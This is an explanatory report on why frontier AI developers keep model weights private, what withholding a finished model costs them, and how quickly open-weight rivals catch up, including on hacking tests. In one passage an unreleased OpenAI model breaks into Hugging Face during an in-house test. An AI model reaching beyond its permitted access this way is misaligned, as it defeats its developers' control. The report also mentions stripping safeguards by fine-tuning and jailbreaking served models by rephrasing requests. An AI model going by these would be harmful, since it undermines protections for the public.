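# Keeping Advanced AI Models Closed for Safety Under Economic Pressure to Release Them

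## What it means to keep an AI model closed

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps its weights private. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their strongest models private, partly because they sell access to those models and partly because they think some of the models would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

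"Closed" refers only to the weights. A company may sell access to a closed model worldwide, or it may run the model on its own machines with no outside users.

### Weights, and how to sell a model without them

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Units in one layer pass signals to units in the next, and a weight is the strength of one of those connections. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by running the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training then refine the model for its intended uses. Developing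 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, including data and specialised staff.

The money spent on training a model produces a set of files containing its weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who copies the files avoids the cost of training, though running the model for many users still takes a lot of chips. The debate about openness is therefore more about the weights than the program code around them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights hold what the model has learned and that an outsider needs them to repurpose it.

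A company can earn income from a model without giving away copies by selling access to it. Customers type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The model runs on servers the developer controls, and only the answer is sent back. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a 10,000-token document with a 2,000-token reply costs 16 cents. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own purposes, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

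Since every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can add safeguards that limit misuse, such as filters, monitoring and account checks. When Anthropic first put a Mythos-class model on general sale in June 2026, its safeguards passed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). However, keeping the weights private does not by itself prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it gains part of the other's ability.

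### Four states of a finished model

Once training ends, the developer has to decide who may use the model and how. The choices come down to four states.

| State | Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only use | Only the company that built it | The research version of Claude behind the Riemann proof | Watch all use, change the model, lock it away |
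| Restricted release | Users the developer has vetted | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Watch use, patch, cut off a user, withdraw the model |
| General release | Any customer, through an app or paid interface | Claude Fable 5.2 | The same, but with far more users and less knowledge of each |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Offer a newer version, with no hold over existing copies |

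At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models are used only inside the companies that developed them. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for over 150 years. A company can also share what a model produces without releasing the model. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by an unreleased model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly.

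A developer has complete formal control over a model it keeps internal. In one case, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during what should have been an in-house test. OpenAI described the model as a research prototype that it had never intended for the public. Gizmodo reported in August 2026 that the company had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. But hardly anyone outside the company can check what it does with the model.

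Restricted release gives chosen outsiders access to the model. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for Claude Mythos 5.2, and on 30 November 2026 the company offered it to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). A provider can also make exceptions for individual users. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that when a US export order shut down access to other versions of Mythos in June 2026, the security firm Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco kept the preview version they had been testing, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

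Claude Fable 5.2, the example of general release, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Anthropic adds strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to Fable and sells it to everyone. One set of weights can therefore be in two states at once, depending on what the developer puts around them. General release can also be reversed. After the same export order came on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. Two weeks later, the US government let the company reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

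Publishing a model's weights is the only form of release in which the developer cannot cut off access by shutting down its own servers. A company can release different models in different ways. OpenAI, for example, keeps its flagship models closed but published the weights of two smaller ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. People often call models like these open source, which usually overstates how much the developer has shared. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach licences that forbid certain uses.

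Bengio and colleagues divide the same range into seven levels according to how much technical access outsiders get, from none to free use of weights, data and code. Their scale does not separate models that any customer can use from models that only vetted customers can use. This distinction matters a good deal if a model could help an attacker break into a power company's network.

A model's release status can change. In August 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and by October OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra among its latest models. Withholding means delaying or refusing general release of a finished model, so it covers both internal-only use and restricted release. A developer can later reverse a decision to withhold a model, but not a decision to publish its weights.

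### The safety case for private weights

Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down a model's files, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers. But it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or reposted. A developer can also fix a flaw in a served model once for every customer, whereas the owner of a downloaded copy may never install the new version, and products built on the old version keep the flaw.

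Holders of the weights can also remove the safeguards, either by deleting the code that filters requests or by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. Licences are a poor substitute for control of the weights. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people working for the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

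A developer that releases a model's weights also can no longer see how people use the copies they run themselves. In a comment to a US government agency studying open weights, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. This is true even though the example comes from OpenAI, which makes its money by selling access to its models.

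The importance of these considerations depends on what the model can do. Published weights let researchers look for flaws, let poorer institutions build on work they could not afford to do themselves, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. Technical measures can also remove some of the risk. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can make a model ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training, though it may also remove some useful ability. OpenAI reported that even the versions of gpt-oss it deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. But other researchers have shown that attackers can defeat such defences by retraining the model, and nobody yet has a reliable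 way to test how well the defences work in practice.

An alternative test is marginal risk, meaning how much danger publishing a model's weights adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This test avoids blaming a model for harms that would have happened without it. But many releases that each add a small, acceptable risk can together add a large one.

Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. Users of served models sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model with no outside users. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Somebody may also steal the weights. The thief would then have the most capable model available, could strip its safeguards, and would have no reputation or customers to lose. The research organisation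 RAND grades protection against theft from security level 1 (SL1), against amateurs, to SL5, against the most capable states. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, though they thought that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Two economic pressures, and the claim about capability

OpenAI faced the choice between these states early, with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared might help people write phishing emails. In 2019 it first published only a small version, then released larger ones in stages. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full weights.

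In 2020, OpenAI sold access to its stronger model, GPT-3, through an API instead of publishing the weights. It said the income would help pay for its research, and that it could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which it could not do once the weights were public. The commercial and safety reasons both favoured keeping the weights closed. Arguments about "economic pressure to release" can overlook this because the phrase covers both selling access to a model and publishing its weights.

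One economic pressure is to sell access. A finished model is expensive to build and earns nothing directly if no customer can use it, so its developer has a reason to move it from internal-only use towards general release. A developer that sells access still keeps the weights private and can add safeguards or take the model down.

The other pressure is to publish the model's weights. OpenAI listed several reasons companies do this, including brand, recruiting, and the hope that outside developers will build on their technology and improve it. But publishing the weights also lets any competitor with enough chips run the model for paying customers. A company that depends on API fees therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to keep its weights private. Its commercial and safety interests conflict over whether to sell access to the model at all.

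The claim at issue is that as a model becomes more capable, keeping it closed becomes harder to justify commercially and its security becomes harder to guarantee. A better model could earn more, so the developer gives up more revenue for each month it withholds the model. The safety benefit of withholding it depends on the developer's lead, which is the time until a rival offers a model of similar capability. If the lead is a few months, the rival's model will soon create the same danger. A more capable model is also worth more effort to steal, and the attackers willing to make that effort include states. Some defences, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years to build, and models will keep becoming more capable in the meantime.

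Commercial pressure to release more capable models works against withholding them, but not against keeping their weights private, because a company can charge more for access to a more capable model without releasing its weights. Greater capability may not always push companies to sell, either. Mills found people inside OpenAI and Anthropic debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use because the models had become so strong. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", while employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI lost no sales when it withheld a research prototype it had never planned to sell, but it is much harder to withhold a model that customers are waiting to buy.

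## What withholding a finished model costs its developer

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up the profit the model would have earned in the meantime, and may permanently lose some customers to rivals. Withholding the model saves little money, because the developer has already paid for most of it by the time it is ready to sell.

### Costs that come before the first sale

The developer has already spent the training money whether it sells the model or withholds it, so that money is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect the decision. The computers that serve customers are partly a sunk cost too, because AI companies reserve chips and data centres years ahead, often under contracts that require payment even if the chips sit idle. Withholding a model saves only the running cost of answering requests, though it also frees some chips for other work.

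The most detailed public figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting effect almost unrelated to the cost of running a model. It came mainly from a rise in the value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares.

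Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion in those six months. The company spent far more on computing for research and future models. On these figures, roughly 85 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after the cost of serving customers. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, had earlier used compute data to estimate a much lower gross margin, about 44% for the second quarter. The two estimates probably differ because they count different shares of the computing bill as a cost of sales. Either way, a developer gives up a lot of money each month it withholds a finished model.

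Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing are much larger than its revenue. Early estimates based on its prospectus were at least $542 billion (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), $750 billion including leased chips (Kahn), and roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). By 10 November, an amended filing listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026.

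Spread evenly, that first year's bill is $5.9 billion a month. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing just to cover bills it has already agreed to pay, before salaries or anything else. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

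Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn put the contracted business that Anthropic had yet to deliver at about $10.8 billion in June, less than it earned in the second quarter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that a company that reserves too little computing loses customers to competitors, while one that reserves too much may not have the revenue to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand falls short.

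Few comparable figures are available for OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, writes that OpenAI reported annualized sales of $25 billion in February 2026, compared with $30 billion for Anthropic by early April, though the two companies calculate the rate differently. PitchBook noted that OpenAI had also filed a prospectus, but the filing is confidential, so it gives outsiders no margins or compute commitments to compare with Anthropic's.

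### The price of a delay

A short calculation shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose a new model would earn its developer a margin of m dollars in the first month, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving. Rivals are catching up, so the margin shrinks continuously at a rate r, and after t months the model earns m × e^(−rt) a month. If the developer sells the model from the start, it earns m/r over the model's lifetime. If it waits D months, it misses the earliest and most profitable part of that stream and loses

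m(1 − e^(−rD))/r

which is a share 1 − e^(−rD) of the lifetime margin.

In a hypothetical example, the model would earn $1 billion in margin in its first month. Its lifetime margin would be $8.7 billion if the monthly margin halved every six months, and $4.3 billion if it halved every three.

| Length of delay | Loss if margin halves every six months | Loss if margin halves every three months |
|---|---|---|
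| 1 month | $0.9 billion (11%) | $0.9 billion (21%) |
| 2 months | $1.8 billion (21%) | $1.6 billion (37%) |
| 6 months | $4.3 billion (50%) | $3.2 billion (75%) |
| 12 months | $6.5 billion (75%) | $4.1 billion (94%) |

When rivals catch up faster, a delay costs a larger share of the model's value but fewer dollars, because the model would have earned less anyway. A developer with a short lead therefore has less to lose than one with a long lead, even though it may feel that it has to launch immediately or lose everything. In both columns, a two-month delay costs less than the $2 billion the model would earn in two months if its margin never fell.

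Each month of waiting also costs less than the month before. In the six-month case, the first month costs about $0.94 billion and the twelfth about $0.27 billion. The pressure to sell is therefore strongest on the day the model is finished, when the developer also knows least about how people might misuse it.

The calculation leaves out customers who never come back. Anthropic has been moving business customers into multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in exchange for lower prices. If a rival signs up a bank on those terms during a two-month delay, the developer could lose several years of that bank's business.

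### If the decline starts at launch

The formula assumes that the margin shrinks on a fixed schedule, whether or not the developer has launched. This is reasonable if rivals are developing the same capability independently. But sometimes the launch itself starts the decline, because rivals see what is possible, copy the product or distil the model.

If the decline starts only at launch, a delay postpones the profit by D months without reducing it, so the developer loses only the value of having the money sooner. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a two-month delay costs about $130 million in the six-month case, compared with $1.8 billion on the fixed calendar.

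In practice, the margin probably declines partly with the calendar and partly with time since launch. If c is the rate of the calendar part, a delay of length D costs a share 1 − e^(−cD) of the lifetime margin. In the six-month case, if half the decline follows the calendar, waiting two months costs 11%, or about $0.9 billion. The developer's next model can also matter. The decline might start at launch, for example, but a replacement might be due on a fixed date, one year after the first model is finished. Waiting two months would then remove the last two months of the first model's life, when it earns least, and cost about $0.6 billion.

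Falling prices are the best evidence that a good part of the decline in a withheld model's value comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every 3.2 months. No single company can stop this by holding back a launch.

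Margins probably fall more slowly than that, because the developer's own serving costs fall along with everyone else's and lower prices bring in more use. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

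### Real values for the calculation

The invented margin of $1 billion a month is plausible for a leading model. Anthropic's revenue minus its reported cost of serving came to about $2.3 billion a month across all its models in the first half of 2026. But m should be smaller than a single model's sales suggest, because many customers who would have paid for the new model will keep paying for the old one, and the developer loses only the difference.

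Withholding a new model costs less if every chip is already busy serving profitable customers, because releasing it would displace some of that work. Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter and spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts. This was the main reason it made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. A company in that position could avoid renting some of this expensive capacity by delaying a launch.

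The US government's export order of 12 June 2026 was close to an accidental experiment on what withholding a finished model costs its developer. It took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline almost as soon as they had launched, while Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, as *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. The effect was similar to delaying the launch by 19 days.

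Anthropic's revenue still grew 144% in the quarter that contained the shutdown. The company could still have lost revenue, because the shutdown lasted only nineteen days of that quarter and customers could fall back on the older models. Estimating the loss would require revenue for each model and the numbers of customers who postponed spending and who went to a competitor. Coverage of the prospectus provides none of these figures. It also doesn't estimate how fast the margin on a single model declines, which is the most important number in the formula.

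Anthropic's accounts show that it could afford a delay. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. A loss of $1.8 billion would be about 1% of that. Holding back one model for two months would not endanger the company, but doing so with every model might, because Anthropic must pay for computing on schedule and committed to those payments expecting rapid growth.

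### Who pays for the harm

So far this counts only the developer's lost profit. The reason to withhold a model is the harm it might do. Let H be the expected harm that a delay would prevent, meaning each possible loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The developer would bear only part of that harm itself, through lawsuits, fines and lost business. Call its share s. A developer that cares only about money withholds the model if

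s × H > m(1 − e^(−rD))/r

H includes only the harm that the delay prevents, so it is small if a rival is about to sell an equally dangerous model.

Suppose the two-month delay that costs the developer $1.8 billion would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 15%. Waiting would save the developer $1.5 billion, which is less than the delay costs, so it sells the model immediately, and everyone else bears the other $8.5 billion of expected harm.

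Users also lose from a delay, so this comparison doesn't quite settle what would be best for society. A hospital that would have paid $1 million for a model might have got $3 million of use from it, so the delay would cost it $2 million. If users as a group lose $5 billion in this way, the delay costs society $6.8 billion, including the developer's loss. Society should still prefer to wait, since that is less than the $10 billion benefit of waiting, but a modest change in the estimates would reverse the answer.

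A more capable model could give the developer more reason to release it or more reason to withhold it. The next table compares the first model with a successor that earns twice the margin, under different assumptions about harm. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Lost margin | Harm prevented | Developer's share | Developer's part of the harm | Commercial choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $1.8 billion | $10 billion | 15% | $1.5 billion | Sell |
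| Successor, harm grows by half | $3.6 billion | $15 billion | 15% | $2.25 billion | Sell |
| Successor, harm triples | $3.6 billion | $30 billion | 15% | $4.5 billion | Withhold |
| Successor, harm triples but the share falls | $3.6 billion | $30 billion | 5% | $1.5 billion | Sell |

As a model becomes more capable, a commercial developer has more reason to sell it if the margin grows faster than s × H, the part of the harm that the developer bears, and less reason if the margin grows more slowly. Greater capability therefore makes withholding harder to justify only in the first case, even for a company with no concern for anyone else.

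The last row matters most for catastrophic risks, because a company can pay only so much and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. PitchBook's analysis used a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic. A company worth that much could pay for less than a fifth of $5 trillion in damage, and less than a fiftieth of $50 trillion. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt the company, a worse disaster doesn't increase its expected loss unless it also becomes more likely, whereas the margin isn't capped in this way.

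Insurance may not make a developer pay for any of a model's risk before something goes wrong. Insurers that could cover a catastrophic AI incident would have a reason to charge more for a riskier model. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such an incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A prospectus tells investors what they might lose, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to write a second one for the public.

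The developer might bear a large share of the losses from a smaller disaster. Anthropic told investors that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulation, damage its reputation and drive customers away. Many of its customers can leave at short notice, so it could lose them within weeks. A government can also cause losses before any harm occurs. The June order took two products off the market over a suspected weakness, and *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company lists lost revenue among the possible effects of such actions. A developer that expects a dangerous launch to end in a shutdown therefore has a selfish reason to wait.

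No leading developer is purely commercial. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. On paper, this lets it count some of the harm to others as its own, which raises s. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's prospectus plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety so that it sounds like a normal company to investors. The people in charge also risk more than their shares, because bankruptcy law would not protect them from a catastrophe that killed everyone. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

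### Withholding as marketing

People often object that withholding a model costs the developer nothing, because calling it too dangerous to sell is good publicity that makes it sound impressive. The usual example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered to only about 40 organisations for defensive security work.

Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Fortune that the programme "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world." Those officers help decide which AI products large companies buy. Through the programme, Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco on their security problems, and a supplier in that position has a good chance of selling them other things later.

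In the formula, a reputational gain of B dollars is subtracted from the cost of the delay. Restricted release reduces the cost further, because vetted users may pay. If they provide a fraction f of the margin that general release would have earned, the delay costs (1 − f) times the original figure, minus B. In the invented example, if vetted users provide 10% of the margin, the two-month cost falls from $1.8 billion to about $1.6 billion, and the publicity would have to be worth that much for the developer to break even. A gain that large is possible for a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales, but nobody has measured it. Early payments from Mythos participants were probably small, since Anthropic agreed to cover the first $100 million of their costs.

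Anthropic's quarterly revenue gives the objection some support. Its sales rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter, when it withheld its best model for almost the whole period, and by $5.4 billion in the third, when Fable 5 was on general sale. If withholding were ruinous, one would expect the smaller rise in the second quarter. But much else changed between the two quarters. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The first explanation also supports the view that withholding is costly, since it means that customers notice quite quickly when a company's products fall behind.

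The delay didn't put investors off. Anthropic was worth around $380 billion when it announced Mythos, and in November it sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. Withholding the model probably did little to attract those investors. Monthly sales growth had already reached 58% in March, before the announcement, and revenue then more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. Investors may have bought shares because the company makes and sells very capable models.

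Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security firm Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but suspected that the company also delayed the release because it lacked the chips to serve such a large model widely. The timing fits his explanation. In May, Anthropic began signing computing deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and in June it put a Mythos-class model on general sale. But Anthropic had also said in April that it was working on safeguards for the model, and the June version included them, so both explanations may be true. If chips were the main constraint, Anthropic gave up little by waiting, and the episode is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety when it has enough chips.

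The marketing argument works best for a short delay that ends in a sale. Security chiefs who admire a company's caution still eventually want to buy from it, and the reputational gain doesn't grow each month the way the lost margin does. The gain may also shrink with repetition. By April OpenAI was reportedly planning a similar limited rollout for a product with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and a company gets less credit for vetting its customers when its main competitor does the same.

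## How quickly rivals catch up, and how selling access helps them

The income a developer loses by withholding a model and the safety everyone else gains both depend on how soon rivals catch up. The developer's income suffers as soon as someone, usually another closed developer, sells a comparable model. The safety benefit lasts until someone offers a model, usually an open-weight one, with the same dangerous ability and no working safeguards. In late 2026 the leading closed developers were weeks apart, and open-weight models were a few months behind them.

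### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual way to measure the lag is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

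By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the previous 29 days. This lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a stronger one, so a figure means little without its date. On the day their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 95 days, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 175 days.

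Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, so it was competing commercially only 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went on general release even sooner, on 13 October, six weeks after Fable 5.1, and tied with it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined score, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By then Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were ahead of both models.

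Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models using a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

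The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

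In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model that Anthropic launched on 9 June. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. On a small company network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking*), a difference too small to mean anything. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42. Neither model got through AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

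The next table presents the estimates on a comparable basis. The lags for hacking, measured when the weights came out, are the differences between release dates.

| Open-weight model and skill | Closed model at a similar level | Lag when the weights came out | Lag at the time of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days (3 December) |
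| Amazon Ergo, general ability | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days (3 December) |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months | 6 to 7 months (October) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months | About 6 months (8 December) |

Timing therefore explains part of the difference between Raschka's three months and Epoch's six to seven. GLM-5.3 was already two months old when Epoch measured its lag, and Moonshot had not yet published the weights of K3.1 Pro. The rest seems to reflect a real difference in lag between skills. On the same day, K3.1 Pro was about two months behind in general ability and about five months behind in hacking. Five months may be a slight overestimate, because K3.1 Pro did at least as well as Mythos 5 and might match a newer model. The difference between skills was larger for its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 32.2% on a set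 of hacking tests on which leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models trail by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web, which probably makes open-weight models look closer than they are.

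The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Estimates collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Only the lag in hacking has clearly shortened, and that is the skill for which developers have most often held models back.

All these figures measure time from the day a closed model became available to outsiders. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know its lead from the day the model is finished. That lead is longer, and only the developer knows by how much.

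### Kimi K3 and what customers will pay for

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with American models within weeks. Three months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is the same model with more training, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Moonshot therefore cut its lag by a month without building a new model from scratch.

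K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It is a quarter of the price of Claude Fable 5.2, so the document and reply that cost 16 cents with Fable would cost 4 cents with Kimi. Other companies can also sell access to K3.1 Pro, and competition among them should push the price towards the cost of running it.

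Studies from before Kimi K3 suggest how customers respond to prices like these. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, which found that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less than closed models of equal ability. Demirer and colleagues also found that the market shares of open and closed models in one online marketplace moved with their relative prices and capabilities, so customers there did switch for at least some of their work.

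Customers seem to switch to cheaper models mostly for work that an older model can already do. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive tasks, such as routine office automation. Many people still pay for the best closed model for harder work, and Interconnects also observes that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Closed developers therefore make most of their profit in the months when a model can do something that no cheap model can, and a developer that withholds the model gives up that profit.

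Moonshot released Kimi K3 early in the quarter when discounts cut into Anthropic's revenue growth. But OpenAI and Google were also competing for the same customers, so it's impossible to tell how much of the discounting was a response to Moonshot.

Björkegren's own study examines how bond markets react to open and closed models. It covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, and tracks US bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. It uses a regression to estimate how much yields moved each day beyond their usual trend, then adds up the daily movements. It also accounts for overlapping windows, since a new model often came out before markets had finished reacting to the last one.

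Yields on long-dated government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open-weight release. Together, the releases had roughly no effect. Neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the best model explained the difference, and Chinese and non-Chinese open-weight models had similar effects.

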